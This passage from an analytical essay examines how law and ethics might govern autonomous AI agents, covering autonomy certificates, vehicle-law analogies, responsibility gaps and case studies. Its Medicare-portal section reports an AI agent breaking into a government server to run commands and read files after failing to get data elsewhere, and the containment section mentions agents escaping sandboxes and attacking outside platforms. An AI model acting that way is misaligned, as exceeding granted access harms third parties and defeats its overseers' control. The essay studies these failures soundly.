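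No binding law appears to grade general-purpose agents on a scale of autonomy, the way J3016 grades driving features. Some laws set a single threshold instead. The EU's data protection law gives people a qualified right not to face significant decisions "based solely on automated processing". A refusal of credit by software alone fits that description, but one that a bank employee has properly considered does not.

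Even a single line between solely automated decisions and other decisions is hard to draw. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit agency makes a solely automated decision when it calculates a score, if the lender then draws strongly on that score. Having a person approve whatever the software recommends may therefore not be enough to take a decision out of this category. A law with five levels of autonomy would need four such lines, and companies would have reason to dispute each of them.

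### American rules for frontier developers

Lawmakers in the United States have focused on the developers of the most powerful models. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, applies to companies that use more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties and must publish how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days.

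Proposals for a federal law follow the same approach. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and government power to block risky training.

In each case, the legal duties depend on the model or its developer, not on how much freedom a deployment gives the model. If one firm has a frontier model answer staff questions and another lets the same model run payroll overnight, the developer's duties are the same for both, and neither firm has any duties under the Californian law. If a third firm left a small, weak model in charge of its payments, the law would not apply to anyone involved.

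The Californian law covers autonomy in its definition of catastrophic risk, which includes a model carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. The law therefore treats autonomy as a feature of some disasters. This makes sense for dangers that come from a model's capabilities, because a model able to design a weapon is dangerous even if it asks permission before each step. But for an agent that sends a client's file to the wrong person, the permissions matter more than the computing power.

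### Autonomy certificates

Feng and colleagues propose a way to fill this gap. An *autonomy certificate* would be a digital document stating the highest of their five levels at which an agent may operate, given its model, instructions, tools and environment. The procedure has five steps:

1. The developer applies to an outside body and gives it a working copy of the agent, deployed privately for testing.
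2. The developer also submits an *autonomy case*, a structured argument that the agent will behave at the stated level and no higher.
3. The outside body runs its own private tests to see whether the agent's behaviour matches the argument.
4. If it does, the body issues the certificate, which the developer stores with the agent's other data so that people and other agents can read it. If not, the developer has to revise the agent or the case.
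5. When the agent or its environment changes, the developer applies for renewal, with a quicker review for minor changes.

For a research agent at Level 3, where the user is a consultant, the autonomy case might include code that keeps the agent from starting before it has shown the user a plan, and logs in which the agent consulted the user at the right points. Private tests matter because a developer who knew the tasks could train the agent to ask for advice on exactly those tasks.

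An autonomy case and a safety case have to prove different things, since an agent could consult its user faithfully and still give dangerous advice. Feng and colleagues suggest that the certificate could serve as evidence in a safety case, for instance that an agent will seek advice before acting in a high-stakes setting. Developers who combine agents from several companies could also use it, since a team of only Level 1 agents would wait for instructions, while a team of only Level 5 agents might communicate too little for anyone to steer it.

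Testing could take considerable human time. If a test has 100 tasks, a human helper spends an hour on each, and the evaluators need two rounds to establish the level, the test takes 200 hours. If the agent changes every month and each change requires a full test, the total is 2,400 hours a year. Eight such agents would need 19,200 hours, roughly what NHTSA estimates that all the companies under its order together spend on crash reporting in a year. An AI system could play the user for much less money, but the results might not show how real people respond.

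Frequent updates are a more serious problem than the cost of any one test. A quicker review for minor changes helps only if someone can tell which changes are minor, and even a small edit to an agent's instructions can change when it asks for approval. The UN vehicle rules suggest a partial solution because they emphasize the manufacturer's procedures and monitoring after sale. A certifier could likewise audit how a developer tests its updates, then spot-check the updates themselves. But a company can have excellent procedures on paper and still release a bad update.

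It is also unclear who should issue the certificates. Feng and colleagues mention government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute, nonprofits such as METR, and commercial firms. A commercial certifier that depends on developers' fees has a reason to be lenient, as credit-rating agencies did before the 2008 financial crisis. A nonprofit may lack the staff to test thousands of agents, and cannot punish a developer that ignores its findings. A government body could have the power to punish developers, but they sell agents worldwide and would not want a separate test in every country.

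The 1958 vehicle agreement deals with the last difficulty through mutual recognition, under which countries accept one another's approvals. During the drafting of the new regulation, Switzerland asked whether a paragraph on the authorities' powers also applied to countries that receive an approval from elsewhere. The British delegate replied that it covered only the authority that grants the approval, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a new UN Global Technical Regulation* (2026). The risk is that, if certificates for agents worked this way, developers could apply wherever the testers were least demanding.

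Another objection to certificates is that no number of clean trials can completely prove that an agent never exceeds Level 3, because testers would have to show that it never skips a consultation it should have made. Many products also span several levels. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* placed ChatGPT Agent at Levels 2 to 4, so its certificate would have to list Level 4, and users would learn little from it about the mode they are in.

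Certificates would therefore work best where ordinary software enforces the limit, such as a block on payments that no person has approved. Testers can verify such a block easily, and it keeps working when the model changes. Certificates would be least reliable where the level of autonomy depends on the agent's judgement, although this is where buyers most need reassurance. A sensible start would be to certify only agents that can move money, alter official records or do other things that are hard to undo.

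### What agents could borrow from vehicle law

The duty to declare operating limits would transfer to general-purpose agents most easily of the main parts of vehicle regulation. A provider could declare which accounts its agent may open, which actions it may take and how much it may spend, and a regulator could check that the software enforces these limits. Such limits concern what an agent may do more than what it can do well, so the law would also have to require evidence that the agent is competent in its main uses.

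Naming one responsible company is harder for agents than for cars. A British regulator can identify one company that is responsible for how a vehicle drives. An agent may combine one firm's model with another's software and a third's tools, under settings chosen by the business that uses it. The EU AI Act divides duties between providers and deployers. Under a scheme for agents similar to the British one, the authorised company could be the one that sells the finished product, and it would have to pass on reports of faults in the model. A business that turned off a safeguard would take over the duties that depend on it. The scheme would not cover someone who downloads an open model and builds an agent at home, and naming a company would not settle who is morally responsible.

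Incident reporting would also carry over to agents, but with a new definition of an incident. NHTSA defines a crash broadly and objectively, as a physical impact that causes or allegedly causes damage, injury or death, so that companies do not have to make fine judgements. A comparable definition for agents might include payments the principal did not authorise, irreversible deletions, and disclosures of private information. The EU AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, but an agent that exceeded its permissions without doing serious harm would not usually qualify.

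The American order would need two changes to cover agents. Its 30-second window is too short, because an agent's errors can stay hidden for months. Investigators would need logs that connect the harm to the action, similar to the driving data that the UN rules require cars to store. NHTSA's decision to leave out near-misses would also be harder to defend, because when a person stops an unauthorised payment at the last moment, the log already contains most of what a report would need.

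Other parts of vehicle law depend on how narrow driving is.

| Part of vehicle law | Why it works for driving | Difficulty with general-purpose agents |
|---|---|---|
| Careful human driver as the standard | Drivers share one task and one set of traffic rules | Each kind of work needs its own standard |
| Tests across foreseeable situations | Similar hazards recur on most roads | Users keep inventing new tasks |
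| Required safe stop | Pulling over is usually safe | The safe stopping point differs from job to job |
| Approval of a whole type | Cars of one type behave much alike | Users' settings and tools change each copy |

Even in driving, it takes work to define what a system must respond to. When an expert from Sentient Futures proposed counting animals as road users in the UN rules, others asked whether a car would then have to respond to insects. The regulators could postpone that question because they already had a list of animal behaviours that a car should handle, but nobody could write such a list for everything an AI office assistant might encounter.

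The difficulties in the table shrink as an agent's job narrows. Regulators could treat an agent that only processes refunds for one shop rather like a vehicle. They could compare it with a human doing the same job, it would face a limited set of situations, and it could stop safely by leaving the refund unpaid and telling a member of staff. This suggests that rules for agents should depend partly on how general the agents are.

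### A rule for each dimension

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel observe that vehicle regulation grades systems by autonomy alone, while the EU AI Act sorts them by overall risk. Either approach can put very different agents under the same rule, which may then be needlessly strict for the safer agent or dangerously lax for the riskier one. They want governance to respond to each dimension of a system's agentic profile.

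Four scales with six ratings each allow 1,296 profiles, too many for a legislature to write a rule for each. Attaching each duty to the dimension that makes it necessary is more practical.

| Dimension | Duty that could depend on it |
|---|---|
| Autonomy | Who must be able to intervene, and how quickly |
| Efficacy | How much evidence of safety the provider needs, and which incidents it reports |
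| Goal complexity | Whether experts must review plans as well as results |
| Generality | Whether the rules of one industry are enough |

A robotaxi would then face heavy duties on evidence and intervention but would stay under transport law. A chatbot that gives advice on any subject would need few emergency controls but could fall under the rules of several industries.

The main obstacle to tying legal duties to autonomy ratings is that the ratings are not yet precise enough for a court, as the doubts about AlphaGo's and Claude's ratings showed. If a higher rating brought expensive duties, developers would argue for a lower one. Legislators could avoid some of these disputes by basing the duties on facts that are easier to check, such as whether an agent can spend money without approval.

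Such a rule would cover changes that the present laws do not. When the owner of a personal agent turns off its approval requests, the agent's autonomy and efficacy rise, but the computing power behind the model and the product's stated purpose stay the same. Under a profile-based law, the provider would have to show in advance that the agent was safe enough to run with that setting.

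## Who is responsible, and how much should be delegated

A law can make a company pay for damage that nobody could have prevented. Blame is harder to assign, because it usually seems fair only if a person knew, or should have known, what might happen and could have prevented it. Delegating a job to a machine can make both conditions harder to meet, since the machine may do something its makers did not expect while its user is busy elsewhere.

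### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that machines that learn can cause harm for which nobody is responsible. The argument has three steps:

1. Manufacturers and operators are responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict its behaviour.
2. They cannot, even in principle, predict the behaviour of a machine that learns.
3. They are therefore not responsible for what such a machine does.

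Matthias thought it unrealistic to stop using these machines and concluded that traditional ideas of responsibility could not close the gap. Blaming the machine would not close it either, because punishment means nothing to a machine.

Step 1 requires more foresight than people normally need to be at fault. Someone who lets a strange dog loose in a playground can't predict which child it will bite, but knows enough to be blamed if it bites one. Likewise, a developer can't predict which website an agent will break into, but it can measure how often the agent exceeds its authority, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6 Sol. A developer that released an agent after a bad result would be responsible for releasing it, and a business that then gave the agent its customers' records would be responsible for sharing them.

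This reply covers carelessness but not every accident. Suppose the developer tested an agent thoroughly, the customer set sensible limits, and the agent still caused a kind of harm nobody had seen before. There may be no one to blame, as when a well-tested drug turns out to have a rare side effect. The companies could still have a duty to explain what happened, compensate the victims and repair the system. So there is a gap in blame, but it is narrower than Matthias suggests. It also shrinks after the first incident, because developers then know to look for that kind of failure.

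A more ordinary problem is working out who did what. *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, connects Matthias's argument with the difficulty of reconstructing events in a complex system. Good logs would help with this, though they would not make the system more predictable.

### Moral crumple zones

People can also be too quick to blame someone. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) examines well-known accidents involving automated systems and the press coverage that followed. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. Similarly, a *moral crumple zone* is a person who takes the blame for an accident despite having had limited control over the system, and so protects the technology's reputation.

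In the accidents at Three Mile Island and on Air France Flight 447, the people at the controls made serious mistakes, but other people had designed the situations in which they made them. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a light on the control panel led the operators to believe that a valve had closed when it was stuck open. On Flight 447 in 2009, ice blocked the plane's speed sensors over the Atlantic, the autopilot disconnected, and the crew suddenly had to fly by hand in conditions where they had little practice.

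The person nearest to an accident may still be at fault. An operator is a moral crumple zone only if they received more blame than their control over the outcome justified. Showing this requires knowing what they could see, how long they had to act and what the company had told them to do.

### Two conditions for meaningful human control

Adding a person to a process solves neither problem if that person cannot affect the result. Critics of autonomous weapons therefore began to demand *meaningful human control*, but policymakers and engineers had no detailed theory of what the phrase meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, supplied one by adapting work on free will by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. It has two conditions:

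- *Tracking* requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances, so that its behaviour changes when those reasons change.
- *Tracing* requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to have a proper moral understanding of it. They must know what it can do and accept that others may hold them responsible for its effects.

Neither condition requires anyone to hold the controls. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* contrasts the theory with engineers' accounts of control, which focus on how directly an operator's actions cause the machine's. A robotaxi that slows down because children are playing near the road is tracking a good reason, although nobody told it to at that moment. A bank clerk who signs every credit refusal a program recommends is a necessary cause of each refusal but contributes no reasons of their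 own.

Whether a system meets the tracking condition depends on whose reasons count. A passenger who is late for a flight has a reason to want the car to speed, but a pedestrian has a better reason to want it to stay within the limit. *Many roads lead to Rome*, an interview study of physicians and decision-support software, points out that anyone who applies the condition must first establish whose reasons are relevant and which principles the system should follow. Traffic law has already settled most of these questions for driving.

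### A safety driver in Tempe

Three cases test these ideas: a pedestrian's death in Tempe, Arizona; a missile strike on a school in Minab, Iran; and a break-in at an Australian health website.

| | Tempe, 2018 | Minab, 2026 | Medicare portal, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people delegated | Driving, with one employee to catch mistakes | Part of the targeting work, though its share is disputed | Research into medical spending |
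| Who could have intervened | The safety driver during the trip, and Uber beforehand | Whoever approved the strike, given time and current information | OpenAI, mainly by setting limits beforehand |
| Who has answered for it | The safety driver in a criminal court, and Uber in a private settlement | No official findings by 26 November | OpenAI, with an apology and before an inquiry |

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe. Uber had delegated the driving to its software and the job of catching the software's mistakes to a safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez.

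In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, the NTSB (2019) found that the software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the crash but kept reclassifying her and never correctly predicted her path. Uber's engineers had not designed it to expect pedestrians outside a crossing. They had also programmed it to wait a second before reacting to an emergency, to avoid braking for false alarms, and had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while the software was driving.

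Vasquez was looking at her phone and looked up about a second before the crash. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or hit her at a lower speed. It named Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause and listed contributing factors, including Uber's poor risk assessment, Uber's weak supervision of its drivers, and the state's lax oversight. Uber had earlier cut the crew of each car from two people to one.

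Prosecutors found in 2019 that they had no basis for charging Uber with a crime. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

*Moral crumple zones*, an Observer column about Elish's work, puts Vasquez, the Uber safety driver, in the same position as the Three Mile Island operators. The comparison is only partly right, because the operators were misled by their instruments, while Vasquez could have seen the road and braked, and watching it was her job. But Uber had given one person a long, monotonous monitoring task that people do badly, and had removed several safeguards that could have made up for a lapse. There was some basis for blaming Vasquez, but the criminal penalties were divided between her and Uber far less evenly than control was.

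Matthias's argument hardly applies here, because the one-second delay was deliberate and engineers could have foreseen its effect without predicting anything the software had learned. The car failed the tracking condition, since a person in the road is a reason to brake whether or not there is a crossing. It is less clear whether the tracing condition was met. Some of Uber's engineers understood the delay, but the company's risk assessment was weak, so it is unclear whether anyone had considered what the delay meant for a driver who was alone and tired or distracted.

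### Software and human decisions in Minab

During the US-Israeli war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026, a strike on a school in Minab killed about 120 children. American forces were using Maven, a targeting system from the software company Palantir, which helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) describes press reports that cite American officials and blame the school strike on outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

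Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

These accounts don't necessarily conflict. If a database still listed the school as a military building, the children would have died even if the software processed the entry as designed and a person approved the result. Planners with paper maps have made the same kind of mistake. The software would be partly responsible if it didn't show how old the information was, assigned unjustified confidence to the target, or processed so many targets that nobody had time to check them.

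The pace is some evidence for the last possibility. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, which would leave a single reviewer almost no time. But twenty teams working in parallel would have nearly half an hour for each target, and planners may have prepared many of the targets long before the war. The total is therefore not enough to determine how carefully anyone considered this target.

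*Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* explains that an operator in the kill chain may have little real control because they may know only what the system shows them, have very little time, and be swayed by how it presents the information. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* warns that a person included in the process may not be effective, especially when the system works faster than people can. A recorded human decision would satisfy a rule that requires one, but it would meet the tracing condition only if someone involved understood both the target and the weaknesses of the information about it.

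Statements that a human always decides can also create a moral crumple zone by directing attention to the approving officer and away from the people who chose the software, maintained the database and set the pace. Without the Pentagon's findings, it is impossible to say whether that focus on the officer would be unfair in this case. An officer who ignored a clear warning would deserve much more blame than one who never saw it.

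### An agent at the Medicare portal

There was no human operator to blame for the June 2026 break-in. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from emails and text messages that a minister released to the Australian parliament. An OpenAI agent was researching medical spending inside the company, without a public model's usual safeguards. After it failed to get non-public data from one government institute, it turned to a portal for statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

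The agent found a way to make the portal's server carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page. It read parts of the internal program files, listed other files and created a small test file. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records.

OpenAI had delegated a research task and let the agent choose its sources. This did not give the agent permission to break into a server, an implied limit that hardly any principal would think to state. Nobody stopped the agent at the time.

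| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has documented the incident, after reviewing billions of past runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, at an address for tips from the public |
| 11 September | The agency's staff notice the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived |
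| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness in its server |

OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the break-in and at least 29 more to report it. Supervising an agent by reading its logs afterwards cannot prevent an intrusion, so real control lay with the people who decided what the agent could access. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher quoted in Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026), said that disconnecting the computer from the internet would have been enough to prevent the break-in.

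Prosecuting the company would be difficult. Blaine Hattie, a lawyer quoted in the same article, said that an agent has no legal personality and so cannot have intent or knowledge. A prosecutor would have to prove that the person or company behind it had the required intent or knowledge, even though they had not directed the agent's action. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) found that American law may not give a clear answer either.

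This is a legal version of Matthias's gap, and one proposed remedy resembles the reply to it. According to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), an official review recommended that the government look at options for a "failure to prevent" offence. Existing offences of this kind, such as those for bribery, generally let a company defend itself by proving that it had adequate procedures. Under such an offence, a court would ask what precautions OpenAI took instead of searching for someone who intended the break-in.

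The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by Australia's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, criticised the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure and called for "meaningful consequences for harmful conduct". The government accepted all 18 recommendations. It plans a dedicated regulator and significant penalties, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), acknowledging that its models accessed government websites without authorisation and that it should have handled its response better.

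The agent failed the tracking condition because it treated a barrier as an obstacle to get around rather than a reason to stop. Dana McKay, a computing researcher, told Information Age that calling the agent "misaligned" was a bit disingenuous, because developers program their models to overcome obstacles. If she is right, this kind of failure was foreseeable.

There was no safety driver or approving officer to blame, so people criticized the company directly. Removing the human supervisor can make responsibility clearer. Britain's law on automated vehicles also does this, by naming one company to answer for the driving. But removing the supervisor does not make the system safer, because it removes a chance to catch mistakes.

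### The argument against fully autonomous agents

If nobody can foresee what an agent will do or intervene in time, one response is not to build it. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell et al., 2025) reviews recent agent products and research, compares their benefits and risks for a range of human values, and concludes that risks to people grow as users cede more control. It argues against developing fully autonomous agents, which it defines as systems that can write and run their own code beyond predefined constraints. It prefers semi-autonomous systems, which keep some human control. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025) takes a similar position.

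In June 1980 a faulty computer chip caused American warning displays to show thousands of Soviet missiles that did not exist. Officers compared the displays with satellite and radar data and concluded that there was no attack. A system authorized to retaliate on its own might have made the same check, but only if its designers had anticipated that kind of fault.

Driverless cars are the clearest evidence against the general claim that risk grows with autonomy. Waymo's passengers have no control over the driving, yet its cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers in the same areas. Letting passengers steer would probably cause more injuries than it prevented.

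This evidence doesn't refute the narrower conclusion, because a robotaxi is not fully autonomous by Mitchell and colleagues' definition. It cannot write new software for itself or decide to leave its operating area. Its developer also had years of data on one task before removing the driver. The safety record supports delegating a well-tested job within enforced limits, but it gives little reason to trust an agent that can change those limits.

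### When human input makes results worse

Human supervisors can introduce errors. In Austin, a remote assistant's wrong answer sent a Waymo car past a school bus. Whether review helps depends on how often the agent is wrong. For example, a reviewer who catches 60% of an agent's errors but overturns 3% of its correct decisions will add more errors than they remove if the agent is rarely wrong.

| Agent's error rate | Errors the reviewer misses | Errors the reviewer adds | Error rate after review |
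|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8% | 2.4% | 10.4% |
| 5% | 2% | 2.9% | 4.9% |
| 2% | 0.8% | 2.9% | 3.7% |

The review nearly halves the weakest agent's errors but almost doubles the best agent's. Review reduces errors only when *e* × *c* is greater than (1 − *e*) × *f*, where *e* is the agent's error rate, *c* is the share of its errors that the reviewer catches, and *f* is the share of its correct decisions that the reviewer overturns. With these values, the break-even error rate is about 4.8%, so the same reviewer can go from useful to harmful as the agent improves.

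This is a stronger argument against overruling a good agent on ordinary decisions than against supervising it, because the table counts every error equally. A reviewer who reliably stops the one decision in a thousand that would bankrupt the company may be worth having even if they add a few dozen small mistakes. The company could also let the reviewer veto only irreversible actions, or have them send doubtful cases to a second person instead of overturning them.

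### Containment

A company can also leave an agent unsupervised but restrict what it can affect. An agent in a simulation with no outside connection, for example, can do little direct harm. This reply is partly consistent with Mitchell and colleagues' position, since their definition of full autonomy excludes an agent that stays within its constraints.

Containment makes an agent less useful. OpenAI's agent could have studied medical spending from a saved collection of public documents, which would have kept it away from the Medicare server, but the collection might not have contained the latest figures. Personal agents are even harder to contain, because people want them specifically to send messages and make purchases.

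The barrier also has to hold against an agent that is good at finding weaknesses. Information Age reports that OpenAI's agents attacked several outside platforms during capability tests in July, and Johnson describes agents escaping sandboxes, the closed environments used for testing. A developer that relies on containment therefore needs evidence about the barrier as well as the agent, preferably from experts who have tried to break out of it. Mitchell and colleagues' argument is strongest for agents that can escape any containment their developers can build.

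### Completing a task and governing people

In November 2026, the leaders of several AI companies argued about how much authority people should eventually hand to AI. Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. People who hold this view argue that it makes sense for people to drive much less once driverless cars are demonstrably safer, and that the same reasoning could apply to curing diseases or preventing disasters.

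Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not be okay with a "handover" of society to AI, though he did not name Anthropic. Earlier that month, Sam Altman of OpenAI, who also did not name Anthropic, said he wanted people "to have the agency over the future".

Amodei called it absurd to suggest that he favoured surrendering free will. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes him as saying that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". He distinguished AI governing society, which he opposes, from AI completing a task such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software from start to finish. He said that more autonomy in such tasks is clearly desirable in many cases and will save many lives. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) adds that he accused rival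 executives of repeating slogans about human control without doing anything different in their products.

*Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman agreed with Amodei. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that Amodei did not address his earlier remarks. In February he said that society would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI, though he has also said that people should stay in charge of many decisions even if they make those decisions less well.

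All of these executives sell agents, so their statements are partly marketing. OpenAI's Dots and Meta's Muse both act in the background on their users' behalf, which is hard to reconcile with a simple rule that people must always be in control. Wang and Altman might answer that users choose to delegate and can stop. That is a good answer for someone's own inbox, but it doesn't settle which decisions a government or a hospital should not delegate.

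Amodei's distinction is clear for driving because the passenger chooses the destination and public law sets the rules, so the car decides very little about how to share benefits and burdens between people. Other life-critical work can involve more of these decisions. A program that finds tumours in scans is completing a task, but one that decides which of two patients receives the only available liver is choosing between their claims. Predicting survival more accurately does not settle whether the younger, the sicker or the longer-waiting patient should come first.

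Open-ended mandates further blur the line between automating a task and governing. Suppose a city tells an agent to reduce road deaths and gives it control of the traffic signals. Engineers already automate tasks such as adjusting a dangerous junction. But to meet its goal, the agent might also slow traffic on the main roads, send lorries through a poorer district and give buses less time at crossings. It would then be deciding whose street is noisy and whose journey is longer, which is normally the work of an elected council, without the council having voted to let an AI system govern.

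A broad mandate is not necessarily a form of government. Someone who lets an agent manage all their household bills has granted a broad mandate, but mostly over their own affairs. A narrow mandate can have wide public effects if many institutions grant it. One shop that uses an agent to reject job applicants affects a few people, but if most employers in a city use the same model, its mistakes could keep someone out of work altogether.

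A more useful dividing line is whether the agent settles conflicts between people who did not choose it, and whether they can challenge the result. By that standard, Amodei's distinction can survive open-ended mandates, but only if someone keeps deciding where it applies as the work changes. The council could decide in advance how to weigh safety against noise and delay, publish the rules, hear appeals and let the mandate expire each year unless councillors vote to renew it. It could also require the agent to refer back any decision that helps one district at another's expense. The agent would then have to recognise such decisions reliably, and the council would need the time and knowledge to judge them.
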